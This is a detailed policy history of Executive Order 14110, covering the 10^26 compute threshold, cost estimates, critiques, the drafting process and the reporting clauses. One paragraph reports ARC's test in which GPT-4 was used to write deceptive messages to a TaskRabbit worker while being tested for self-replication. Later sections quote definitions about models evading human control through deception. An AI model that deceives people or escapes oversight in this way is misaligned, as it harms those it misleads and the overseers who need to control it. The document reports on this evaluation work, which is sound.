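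The June testimony, the July paper and the September testimony all contain 10^26, but they are best counted as two independent sources at most, and possibly as one. Alstott states in a footnote that his testimony builds on Matheny's, and the two men had worked together at the White House before RAND. Neither is listed among the paper's authors or in its acknowledgements. However, Collins had been their colleague, and the authors held a workshop on a draft before publication, so either group could have got the number from the other before July. Both groups may also have started from the same public estimates of how much compute existing models had used.

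Even so, the people in that conversation had not agreed on a number. An official who consulted them in 2023 could have heard anything from about 2 × 10^25 to 10^27.

### The size and price of a 10^26 run

By the formula given earlier, a model with 500 billion weights that trains on 33 trillion tokens uses almost exactly the threshold amount:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26

The threshold of 10^26 operations is about 300 times the compute used to train GPT-3. The research organisation Epoch estimated that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, according to a TIME article on the website of CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank on military affairs. OpenAI has not published the figure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year, which would close the fivefold gap in about fourteen months.

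Clark worked out the price in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, starting from the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip:

1. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers.
2. In a well-run training job it achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that, or 8 × 10^14.
3. At that speed 10^26 operations take 34.7 million chip-hours.
4. At $2 per chip-hour the bill is about $69 million.

Clark then added 50 percent for bugs and failed runs, bringing the total to $104 million. On the older A100 chip, the cost before that addition would be about $119 million. Heim and Koessler estimated $70 million, and Anderljung and colleagues estimated nearly $100 million or more. These estimates cover computing time, not salaries or the experiments that precede a large run.

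The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 therefore determined who had to report. Clark thought very few companies had spent $100 million on a single run, whereas many had spent more than $10 million. The European Union chose 10^25 for its AI Act, and Clark predicted it would regulate far more companies than it expected.

Journalists often misstated the unit. CIO Dive, a trade publication, and the Associated Press, in a story carried by KSL as *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024), described the threshold as 10^26 operations per second, but it is a total for the whole training run. A machine that fast would be a million times faster than the minimum speed at which the order covered computing clusters.

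### Why officials set the line there

None of these documents names the person who chose the number for the order, but officials did explain its aim. One told Paul Scharre of CNAS that the threshold was meant to exclude current models but probably cover the next generation of leading ones, according to an article on the CNAS site. A senior official told reporters much the same, according to CIO Dive, but began with "My understanding is", which sounds as if the official was passing on a specialist's explanation.

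10^26 is the only power of ten that fits that aim, so the shared number is weak evidence of copying. A threshold of 10^25 would have covered GPT-4. A threshold of 10^27 would have been about fifty times GPT-4's compute, and if training compute grew fourfold a year, no model would have reached it until nearly three years after GPT-4.

The aim of exempting existing systems is a slightly better clue. Alstott had justified 10^26 to the Senate by saying it was above the training compute of every existing system, and Egan and Heim show that a specialist could reasonably want existing systems included. But the White House was relying on the leading companies' cooperation, so it had its own reasons to spare products already on sale.

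The package that Matheny presented in April, six months before Biden signed the order, is more distinctive than the number. He proposed using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to make private companies report on their computing clusters, training runs and models. Many people were calling for AI regulation that spring, but far fewer proposed using that law to get reports on computing clusters.

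### The threshold for computing clusters

The order's other threshold, 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster, applied only if the machines were connected by links faster than 100 gigabits per second. A cluster at that threshold would take 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, or 29 days at a realistic 40 per cent of full speed.

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the order's cluster would hold some 100,000 of them. That is ten times Alstott's figure and a hundred times Matheny's. The difference is easier to judge by how long each cluster would take to train a model that reached the threshold:

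| Source of cluster threshold | H100 chips | Time for 10^26 operations at 40 per cent of maximum speed |
|---|---|---|
| Matheny | 1,000 | About 8 years |
| Alstott | 10,000 | About 290 days |
| Executive Order 14110 | 100,000 | 29 days |

Matheny's threshold would have covered many clusters too small to train a reportable model in practice. Alstott's is roughly the size of the smallest cluster that could train one within a year. The order's threshold is high enough that a company could finish a 10^26 run in under three months on a cluster a third of the reportable size. It would have to report the run but not the cluster. An H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which halves both the training times and the number of chips needed to reach the order's cluster threshold.

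Matheny and Alstott had counted chips, whereas the order measured capacity. Capacity is the better measure because a chip count becomes misleading when faster chips come out. The change also means that someone with technical knowledge converted the idea into a different unit and set it at a different level, rather than simply copying the threshold from RAND's public testimony.

### The case for counting compute

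Heim and Koessler, both then at GovAI, made one of the fullest arguments for compute thresholds. The first advantage they give is that developers can work out how much compute a model will use before training it. They add that companies have a strong incentive to estimate this accurately because large runs cost so much.

The measure is also hard to evade. A company could train a model to do badly on a particular benchmark with little loss to its usefulness, but cutting training compute to stay under a limit, with nothing else changed, produces a worse model. Outsiders can check the figure too. Egan and Heim point out that cloud companies bill by the hour, so they can work out how much compute a customer has used without looking at its data.

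The threshold exempts small developers because they can't afford a training run large enough to reach it. A firm that can pay $100 million for one run can afford the paperwork, and a university laboratory will stay far below the limit.

Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for danger. More compute generally means lower loss, and lower loss generally means more ability. Greater ability makes harm possible, but the amount of harm also depends on who wants to cause it and how well society can defend itself. Because these relationships are imprecise, they want regulators to use compute only as a first filter to select models for closer examination, and to base decisions about safeguards on what the examination finds. European law similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they create, whether or not anyone has shown that they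 do harm.

They judged that the order largely followed this approach, since it required reports and did not prohibit anything. They also noticed some indirect pressure, because a company that has to tell the government how it protects its model weights will not want to report that it has no protections.

### Hooker's critique and the replies

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, published a year after *Frontier AI Regulation*, Hooker (2024) called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She objected that no government had explained why it chose 10^26 or 10^25 rather than another number. The documents from 2023 support her objection, since Matheny introduced his figures with "e.g." and Anderljung and colleagues introduced theirs with "say".

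Later specialists have not agreed on a number either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international AI agreements, four of which cap training compute. The caps range from 10^24 to 10^27, a thousandfold difference. The order's threshold reflected the scale of the leading models in 2023 rather than a measurement of danger.

Hooker's main argument is about the link between compute and ability. She observes that small models increasingly beat much larger ones, and cites Meta's Llama-3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the weights. The number of weights exaggerates the difference in compute, because Meta trained the smaller model on far more text. But the example still supports her. By the usual formula, Llama-3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 operations to train and Falcon 180B about 4 × 10^24, so the better model used roughly a fifth of the compute.

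Defenders of thresholds can accept that some small models outperform larger ones, because a first filter works as long as the most dangerous models are among those that used the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the leading language models have consistently been the ones with the most training compute, so new dangers will probably appear in those models first.

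This reply works for the first model with a dangerous ability but not for later ones. Once a leading company has built a model with an ability such as helping someone design a pathogen, better algorithms will let other developers reach the same ability with less and less compute, until they can stay below the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues had identified this problem in the same appendix that proposed 10^26. They also saw that someone could download a model trained with just under the threshold amount of compute and continue training it past the threshold.

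Compute spent after the main training run also makes it harder to set a threshold. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that fine-tuning and similar improvements can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They still preferred to count only the main run, partly because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. They suggested that regulators could allow for future improvements by setting the threshold about ten times lower. They expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual.

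In late 2024 OpenAI released its o1 models, which improve their answers by doing much more computation each time someone asks a question. None of that computation counts towards a training threshold. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that once required 10^26 training operations may need only 10^24 in a system that works this way, and no existing threshold regime accounts for the difference. Hooker had warned about this kind of computation in July 2024, before o1 was released.

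The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, takes a position between the two sides. In its *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, LawAI accepts that regulators need some threshold and that any threshold will become obsolete, so it wants the law to make updating quick and easy. It still prefers thresholds based on compute, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer's characteristics.

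The order's figures applied only until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions, which it then had to revise regularly. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested a more automatic approach, in which a formula would lower the threshold as new models did better on standard tests, much as American law adjusts dollar amounts for inflation.

Better algorithms are a reason to lower the limit over time, but cheaper computing is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $10 million after seven years, and a limit meant for the largest companies would start to cover smaller ones. Hooker proposes replacing fixed numbers with a limit that tracks a percentile of the models released each year, together with an index of several risk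 measures. But a developer could not be sure before training whether the rules would apply, because that would depend on what its competitors released.

How much these weaknesses matter depends on what happens to a model above the threshold. The investor Ben Horowitz, quoted in the KSL story, asked what would happen if 10^26 operations were what it took to cure cancer. Under Biden's order, the developer would have had to file a report. Dean Ball, a critic of compute thresholds, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that the order's threshold was a "plausible first draft" if the purpose was to get OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta to tell the government about their plans. He expected it to be ineffective for any rule that imposed real costs on developers.

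## How the White House wrote the order in 2023

When Matheny proposed reporting rules to Congress in the spring of 2023, senior White House staff were only starting to treat AI as a priority. The chief of staff's office led the work on the order. Its leaders came to the subject through ChatGPT, social media and online fraud, and relied on a smaller group of specialists for the parts about weapons, cyberattacks and powerful models.

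### ChatGPT in the Oval Office

In early April, President Biden met in the Oval Office with advisers including chief of staff Jeff Zients, deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed and science adviser Arati Prabhakar. An aide typed requests into ChatGPT, which turned a Supreme Court ruling about the Delaware River into a Bruce Springsteen-style song, according to Diamond's *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, a CNN report from that June. The meeting also covered cybersecurity and jobs, and Biden ended it by reminding the advisers that AI should be a top priority. That month he also saw AI-made pictures of himself and his dog, and deepfakes (realistic fake videos) of himself, a White House official told Landers and Barr (2023) for *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*.

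ChatGPT was the main reason for the new attention. Diamond writes that it turned AI from a marginal concern at the White House into a central one. Several outside advisers told him that until then they had worried the administration was neglecting AI. But Ben Buchanan, the former CSET scholar on the White House staff, said in an interview with the Washington AI Network (2024) that AI had been a priority since 2021, and gave the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* as an example.

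Reed's account largely reconciles the two. On the Sidecar podcast episode *From White House Strategy to Youth Safety Tools*, he said some colleagues, particularly on the national security side, had been worrying about AI before ChatGPT, but "most of us didn't see it coming". He had no obvious reason to play down his foresight. The people who had worked on chips and AI since 2021 therefore had ideas ready when their superiors became interested, but they had not created that interest. Without ChatGPT, an order this large would have been unlikely in 2023, whoever worked at the National Security Council.

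Senior officials also believed Washington had waited too long to regulate social media, and Biden connected that delay with mental health problems among young people. This gave them a reason to act quickly on AI regardless of their views on catastrophic risk.

### Who led the work

Zients became chief of staff in February and, according to a colleague, acted as an "accelerator". He told Diamond that the government had to measure its time on AI in weeks. From the spring, his office directed meetings of senior officials two or three times a week, and Biden's closest advisers regularly discussed AI at their Saturday strategy sessions. One of the first jobs was to list existing regulations that might apply to AI and note where new ones were needed. Reviews like this tend to produce long lists of tasks for agencies, and most of the order became such a list.

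Reed led the effort across the government. He had been Bill Clinton's chief domestic policy adviser and Biden's chief of staff during the Obama administration. From 2015 to 2020 he advised Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that helps parents judge films, apps and websites, and he was a lead negotiator of California's 2018 consumer privacy law. *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* (Common Sense Media, 2025), which announced his return to the nonprofit, lists these posts. His experience was in protecting children and consumers from technology companies, and nothing in this career suggests that he belonged to the AI risk community.

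Reed's stated worries fit that background. In the Sidecar interview, he mentioned AI-assisted weapons, a targeted pandemic and cyberattacks, but called them "theoretical downsides" that people could lose sleep over if they wanted to. In the near term, he was more worried that AI would worsen the human weaknesses that social media already brought out. By then he worked for Common Sense Media again, which might explain the emphasis. But in October 2023, while still in office, he had spoken mainly about fake images and voice cloning. He told the Associated Press that software could turn three seconds of someone's voice into an entire fake conversation (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order*).

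Reed says he is not a technology expert, and he credited "a couple of great people" with driving the work on the order. He did not name them in that answer, but Buchanan was probably one. Buchanan, a security specialist from the group that formed in 2021, had been the NSC's director for technology and national security. In June 2023, about four months before Biden signed the order, he became the White House special adviser on AI. CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024) introduces him as working in the chief of staff's office, which was in charge of the order. Buchanan called Elizabeth Kelly, another White House aide who later headed the government's AI Safety Institute, "a key partner in the executive order".

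Among other offices, Jake Sullivan's NSC staff dealt with cyber risks and the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies. Landers and Barr report that Biden told his cabinet to develop recommendations together, and that the Commerce and Homeland Security departments led on national security policy. RAND also supplied material, though the extent is disputed.

### Bargaining with the companies

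In May Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris brought the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to the White House. Biden told them their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". At the companies' request, officials held another meeting, on cybersecurity threats, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

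Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that officials raised the need for voluntary commitments at the May meeting, then worked with the companies on the text until July. In June an official told CNN to expect an announcement the following month. Reed says competition law kept the companies from agreeing on common practices in private, so the White House became "the table they could gather around".

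Biden announced the result on 21 July. Amazon, Meta and Inflection had joined the original four, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), from a privacy organisation in Washington. The text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), contains eight promises:

| Promise | Main concern |
|---|---|
| Red-team new models, using both staff and outsiders | Weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication, bias |
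| Share information about dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards | Misuse and unexpected abilities |
| Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | Theft |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Unsafe behaviour after release |
| Label or watermark AI-made audio and images | Deception |
| Publish reports on each model's abilities, limits and tests | Openness to users and the public |
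| Give priority to research on bias, discrimination and privacy | Harm to individuals and groups |
| Use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change | Public benefit |

The first three are closest to the concerns of the AI risk community, though others share them. The text describes unreleased weights as core intellectual property, and a company would want to stop competitors from stealing them even if it saw no risk of AI catastrophe. Buchanan traces the public reports, sometimes called model cards, to civil society groups.

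The promises required little of the companies at first. Those about particular models covered only generative models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and anything else already released. That meant no product on sale that day had to undergo the promised tests. The companies promised to test major public releases, so a company could train a stronger model and use it internally without breaking that promise.

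This scope also helps explain the order's threshold, which officials likewise set to leave out existing models. Nobody could measure whether a model met the July text's standard, because the text did not define "more powerful", so an official turning that standard into a legal duty would have needed a number. But the July text did not mention compute or require companies to tell the government about a training run or a computing cluster, so those ideas must have come from elsewhere.

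The commitments were also hard to enforce. Zients acknowledged that they specified no particular consequence for breaking them, though he promised to use "every lever" the federal government had, according to KSL's *Top AI developers commit to security testing, clear labeling of AI-generated content*. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered much the same issues. The White House presented them as a first step towards binding rules, which Zients's staff were already preparing.

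On 12 September eight more companies signed the commitments: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Several were better known for chips or business software than for building the largest models, so the second round probably broadened support more than it extended testing. The White House said that day that it was developing an executive order and had consulted 20 other governments on them.

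### Where the list of tests came from

The commitment on red-teaming listed five areas that deserved "significant attention": whether a model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to develop or use; whether it can help find and exploit flaws in software; what happens when it uses tools or controls physical systems; whether it can copy itself; and whether it poses societal risks such as bias.

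Most of this list would have occurred to any security official or civil rights lawyer. But in 2023 self-replication, in which a model copies itself, was mainly a concern of researchers who feared that people might lose control of AI, so its inclusion is the best clue to the list's origin.

OpenAI had published a similar set of tests in March, in the system card (a report on a model's risks and safeguards) included in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company began recruiting outside testers in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT, and eventually used more than 50 experts in subjects from chemistry to fairness. For the weapons tests, they put a set of questions to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. GPT-4 sometimes saved hours of research with no loss of accuracy, although OpenAI noted that information alone is not enough to build a weapon. The company found that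 GPT-4 was not vastly better than earlier models at cyberattacks, but thought it could make some steps cheaper.

OpenAI gave the replication test to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team was known as ARC Evals. The team tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, which in the real world might require earning money, renting computers and running further copies on them. In one exercise, ARC used GPT-4 to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs. OpenAI reported ARC's conclusion that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating and gathering resources autonomously, and called the risk speculative but possible for more advanced systems.

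In May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out a broader plan for such tests. It discussed harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and called for developers to assess whether a model is able to cause such harm and whether it is inclined to. To help with the first question, it listed nine dangerous abilities, including cyberattacks, acquiring weapons, deception, political strategy and "self-proliferation". It reported that ARC had also tested Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before its wider release.

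| Area in the July commitments | GPT-4 system card, March | Shevlane and colleagues, May |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological weapons | Tested, along with nuclear weapons | Listed as weapons acquisition |
| Cyberattacks | Tested | Listed |
| Tool use and control of physical systems | Listed as interactions with other systems | No separate entry, but recommends testing models with their tools |
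| Self-replication | Tested by ARC | Listed as self-proliferation |
| Bias and discrimination | Tested | Outside the paper's subject |

The system card matches the White House list more closely than the May paper does. It covers all five areas and uses the term "self-replication" in a note explaining ARC's test, while the list leaves out most of the nine abilities in the May paper. Neither the commitments nor Buchanan's account identifies who wrote the list, so the connection is an inference from this comparison. Still, a company in the negotiations had already run nearly the same programme, so promising to repeat it would have added little to that company's work.

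Researchers well beyond OpenAI were also discussing these tests. The May paper had 21 authors, including ten from Google DeepMind, two from OpenAI and one, Jack Clark, from Anthropic. Those were three of the four companies at the White House that month, and the acknowledgements include Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the fourth. Another author was Markus Anderljung of GovAI, who led *Frontier AI Regulation* two months later. Some of these researchers had attended a workshop on dangerous abilities in February, well before the negotiations started.

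The test list is therefore good evidence of the AI risk community's influence, though that influence probably came through the companies. ARC had persuaded two developers to let it test for a danger that few politicians had heard of. Once the companies had accepted such a test, officials could include it in a White House document without winning an argument about whether machines might escape control. Someone in government still had to agree to include it, and Buchanan's staff were better prepared than most to understand its purpose.

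Which risks got tested depended partly on who chose them. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* acknowledges that the way OpenAI found experts probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies were already thinking about. Most of the testers had ties to English-speaking Western countries. The White House list brought some of that bias into government policy.

Shevlane and colleagues had asked for more than the companies promised the White House in July. They wanted governments to require outside audits of highly capable models and to consider a formal system for reporting the results of extreme-risk tests. The companies promised to use independent experts, but no regulator would choose the experts or judge their findings. Shevlane and colleagues also warned that tests can miss abilities nobody has thought to look for, and that a developer who trusts the tests too much may release a dangerous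 model.

### Obama's advice and Biden's interest

Barack Obama joined the effort in June. Biden raised AI with him by phone and again over lunch, according to the Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months* (2023). At Biden's request, Obama then talked with Zients, Reed and Sullivan. He also spoke to company leaders, researchers, advocacy groups and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer.

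The former president's aides told reporters that he had helped draft the policy, but the work they described was advice and persuasion. He pressed company leaders about national security and also about bias and discrimination, and an official from his office said he wanted to protect the integrity of public information. The aides also credited him with a key role in the companies' agreement to test models before release. He may have helped secure it, but negotiations had started in May, before those June conversations. His support probably made the project easier to push through the government, but it does little to explain the technical provisions.

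Biden seems to have been more involved than presidents usually are. A White House official told ABC News that he took part throughout the drafting. Boak and O'Brien report that his cabinet and his council of science advisers each discussed AI at two meetings. In June he met researchers and advocates in San Francisco and told them to take as long as they needed. These accounts came from staff promoting the order, so they may flatter him, but they are consistent about what caught his attention.

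Biden worried mostly about deception. He wanted labels on AI-made content because of the fake images and voices he had seen and heard, and he worried about scammers calling older people and sounding like a relative. Buchanan recalls Biden saying that he could not tell a deepfake of himself from the real thing. Scientists also showed him how AI could help them model extreme weather, and a physicist explained how it might help explore the origins of the universe.

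In these accounts, loss of control comes up mainly in connection with a film, *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, which Biden watched at Camp David with Reed. Reed said the president "saw plenty more to worry about" in its rogue AI. The film cannot have started the project, because Biden's staff had already been working on AI for months when it came out in July 2023.

### What other groups and departments supplied

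Civil rights groups and unions, which were part of the Democratic Party's coalition, pressed the White House to address harms that AI was already causing. The American Civil Liberties Union was among those that met officials, and in July Harris held a meeting with civil rights, labour and consumer protection leaders. Records of these meetings, like those of meetings with the AI risk community, do not show who wrote any particular clause.

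These groups could also build on existing policy. Officials called the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* a foundation of their approach, and earlier in 2023 Biden had signed a separate order telling agencies to root out bias in the technology they used. At the CSIS event in December 2024, Buchanan described the later order as a narrower, more concrete version of the Blueprint's vision. He said it covered health care, hiring, housing and "some national security, but not a ton". His description is credible because he is a national security specialist and had little reason to play down his own field.

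Police use of AI was one of the hardest subjects. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former OSTP official who helped write the Blueprint, told the Associated Press that the government struggled over what to do about law enforcement, including at the border. He cited drones and facial recognition, which works less well for some racial groups and has contributed to mistaken arrests. The dispute concerned systems already in use, regardless of how much computing power it took to train them.

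The order also built on the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency in the Commerce Department. In January 2023, NIST had published a voluntary framework to help organisations find and manage the risks of their AI systems. The July commitments name the framework as a possible basis for shared standards, and the order told NIST to develop standards for testing. Asking NIST to write guidance on AI safety would therefore have been a natural step even if nobody in the White House had worried about self-replicating models.

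Work on much of the order's material about the government's own use of AI was also under way. By June, the Office of Management and Budget was preparing guidance for agencies on buying and using AI, and CNN was already calling the guidance long-awaited. The final order assigned more tasks on government use than on any other subject. These provisions would probably have been included without the AI risk community or the fear of deepfakes, since agencies were starting to buy the technology and had to know what rules applied.

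Reed told Sidecar that, as far as he and his colleagues could tell, the order was the longest executive order in American history, partly because cabinet members were so enthusiastic and each wanted their own department to do what it could. He also thought the subject's novelty made agreement easier, because officials hadn't yet worked out which territory to defend. By contrast, departments had argued for months over the chip controls, whose costs they could foresee.

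The catastrophic-risk provisions were a small part of an order with many contributors, but existing law let the president give them unusual force. Biden cared a great deal about labels for AI-made content, yet Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that the administration had no authority to make companies apply them. Officials could, however, use the Defense Production Act for safety tests of powerful models. A provision's strength therefore depended on whether lawyers could connect it to national defence as well as on how much the president wanted it, which favoured people who had thought about AI as a security problem.

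Reed and Buchanan described the order differently. Reed considered it a code of best practice and thought its most important parts were the voluntary commitments that the companies had already been eager to make. Buchanan emphasised compulsion, saying the order used a wartime authority to make sure the companies actually did the safety tests and gave the government much more detail than they had promised to publish. Reed was defending the order after Trump had revoked it and critics had called it heavy-handed, so he had reason to stress how little it required. Buchanan's description is closer to what the Defense Production Act added.

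### The last week of October

On Thursday 26 October, Biden met his aides in the Oval Office to settle the text. They had planned to meet for 30 minutes but took 70, in a week that also included a mass shooting in Maine, the Israel-Hamas war and the election of a new House speaker. In June, officials had talked of issuing executive orders that summer, so they were behind their own schedule, but they had worked quickly for an order that gave tasks to so many agencies.

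That Sunday, an official told reporters that agencies would have between 90 days and a year to complete their tasks, and that the safety and security tasks would be due first. Some of the work on catastrophic risk was therefore among the earliest due.

Biden signed the order on Monday 30 October in the East Room, in front of about 200 people from the AI world. The G7 published a code of conduct for AI developers the same day. Buchanan says the code drew heavily on the commitments that American companies had negotiated in Washington that summer. The commitments that shaped it may have included a list of tests that OpenAI had largely worked out for itself.

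Two days later, the AI Safety Summit that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had convened began at Bletchley Park, with Harris due to attend. The summit gave the White House an obvious reason to finish the order by the end of October, so that the vice president could arrive with an American policy. But it does not explain the order's contents, because Zients's staff had been working on them since long before that week. On 31 October Biden invited four leading senators on AI to the Oval Office to discuss what Congress might do.

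## The reporting rules for powerful models, clause by clause

Section 4.2 of the order made AI developers report to the Commerce Department, and section 3(k) defined the models they had to report on. In describing dangers, both sections share wording with two texts from July 2023, the proposal *Frontier AI Regulation* by Anderljung and colleagues and AI companies' voluntary commitments. Researchers had wanted companies to meet safety requirements, but the order mostly required them to report what they were doing.

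### How section 3(k) defines a dangerous model

Section 3(k) defines a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning to predict parts of raw text or images without human labels). The model must have at least tens of billions of parameters and work in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gives three examples of such tasks, all of which resemble passages in the July paper by Anderljung and colleagues or in the commitments that the White House published the same month.

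| Danger | *Frontier AI Regulation*, July | Voluntary commitments, July | Section 3(k), October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | A non-expert could design and synthesize new biological or chemical weapons | Models could "lower barriers to entry" for designing, acquiring or using biological, chemical or radiological weapons | With a lower "barrier of entry", non-experts could "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
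| Cyberattacks | "unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities" | Models could aid "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | "powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" |
| Loss of control | "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" | Models could copy themselves | "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" |
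| Disinformation | Models could produce persuasive, personalised disinformation | Not on the list of tests | Not mentioned |

The entry on loss of control is the best textual evidence of borrowing. Two writers are unlikely to have independently chosen the clumsy phrase "through means of", where "through" would do, and followed it with the same pair of nouns. The shared topic alone would be weak evidence, since many people worried in 2023 that AI might escape human control. Officials could have copied the phrase from the published paper, or someone who worked on the paper could have supplied it. Tantum Collins, one of its authors, had belonged to the White House technology group. Both texts could also draw on an earlier document.

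The entry on weapons seems to combine the two July texts. "Non-experts" and "synthesize" match the paper, while the lowered barrier and the verbs "acquire" and "use" match the commitments. Anderljung and colleagues warn in a footnote of harm from "automation of vulnerability discovery and exploitation". This is very close to the order's wording on cyberattacks, but the match is weaker evidence because security specialists use these terms all the time.

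Other parts of the definition come from elsewhere. The conditions about broad data and self-supervision follow an older academic definition of a foundation model, which the July paper also quotes. The list of things at risk resembles the definition of critical infrastructure in federal law. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), a critical brief from the Mercatus Center, quotes the Defense Production Act's version, which names "national economic security and national public health or safety". The order has nearly the same series. "Dual-use" is an export-control term for goods with both civilian and military uses, whereas the paper and the commitments both used "frontier". These choices look like the work of government lawyers and security officials who were fitting an idea from researchers to the laws they planned to use.

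The drafters also added radiological and nuclear weapons to the definition, which completed the government's standard category of CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats. They dropped disinformation, probably for legal and political reasons. The reporting duty relied on a defence statute, and a duty to tell the government how persuasive a model was would have invited a free-speech challenge. Even with disinformation left out, Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote in 2024 that section 4 of the order contained a plan "to control speech".

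The order also added a minimum size of tens of billions of parameters. Anderljung and colleagues had put no minimum in their definition, though Matheny had suggested that companies report models with more than 100 billion parameters. A minimum exempts small developers, but it also exempts small models regardless of their capabilities. Llama-3 8B, the efficient model in Hooker's critique of compute thresholds, would have been too small to qualify even if it could design a pathogen.

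The order was stricter than the paper in two respects. A model met the definition even if its developer released it with safeguards against dangerous uses, so a company could not avoid reporting by training the model to refuse harmful requests. The order also covered some narrow models, whereas Anderljung and colleagues had left narrow models, such as those that search for toxic compounds, to other rules. Its interim thresholds applied to any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the main threshold. This fits awkwardly with the order's definition, which required a model to be useful in a wide range of contexts.

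The three examples had little immediate effect on who had to report. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, compute alone determined whether a model was covered, and nobody had to show that the model could deceive its overseers. But the third example did put loss of control into a federal definition alongside weapons and cyberattacks, although the order's opening statement of purpose does not mention loss of control. A security official who had not read the AI risk community's papers would probably have written the first two examples and might well have left out the third.

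### What companies had to report

Section 4.2(a) gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports. The duty applied to companies developing dual-use foundation models or "demonstrating an intent to develop" them, and it had no end date.

Companies first had to describe their current and planned training, including how they protected the process against "sophisticated threats". This protection matters even if nobody steals anything, because spies or saboteurs could tamper with training to plant hidden flaws in a model. Asking about plans also meant that officials could learn of a model before it existed, which the July commitments had not provided for.

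Second, companies had to report who owned and possessed the model weights, and which physical and digital measures protected them. In July the companies had promised the White House more than this, saying they would give access to unreleased weights only to staff whose jobs required it, keep the weights in a secure environment and run a programme to detect insider threats. The order set no security standard, so a company with poor security could have complied by describing it accurately.

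Red-team results were the third subject. The order did not explicitly require companies to test their models. Until NIST issued guidance, they had to send the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", so a company that had run no tests would have had no results to send. The promise to test came from the voluntary commitments. The two documents reinforced each other, because a company that had publicly promised to test would have been embarrassed to file an empty report. But a developer that had not signed the commitments, or that kept a model for internal use, had less reason to test.

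The duty to report computing clusters applied more widely than the duties on models. It covered "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities", so a university with a large enough machine would have had to report it. Owners had to disclose that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had, but not what they used it for. In this respect the order was closer to Matheny's April testimony than to the March testimony, which had suggested tracking how owners used AI hardware.

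Section 4.2(b) required the Commerce Department to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence when it replaced the interim thresholds. The list included no agency concerned mainly with consumers or civil rights, which is another sign that the drafters saw these rules as a security measure.

### The interim list of tests

Section 4.2(a) also names four subjects on which companies had to report any tests they had already done. The list was to apply until NIST finished its guidance on red-teaming, which was due six months after the reporting duty began. It closely follows the July commitments:

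| July commitments | Interim list in the order | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological weapons | Biological weapons developed, acquired or used by non-state actors | Narrower |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in software | Finding flaws in software and developing ways to exploit them | Little |
| Tool use and control of physical systems | Use of software or tools "to influence real or virtual events" | Broader |
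| Models that "self-replicate" | "self-replication or propagation" | Slightly broader |
| Societal risks such as bias | None | Removed |

The four subjects appear in the same sequence in both documents, so the drafters almost certainly worked from the July text, which their own colleagues had negotiated. They probably removed bias because it was hard to connect to national defence. The odd phrase "real or virtual events" resembles "real or virtual environments" in the order's definition of AI, which comes from a statute.

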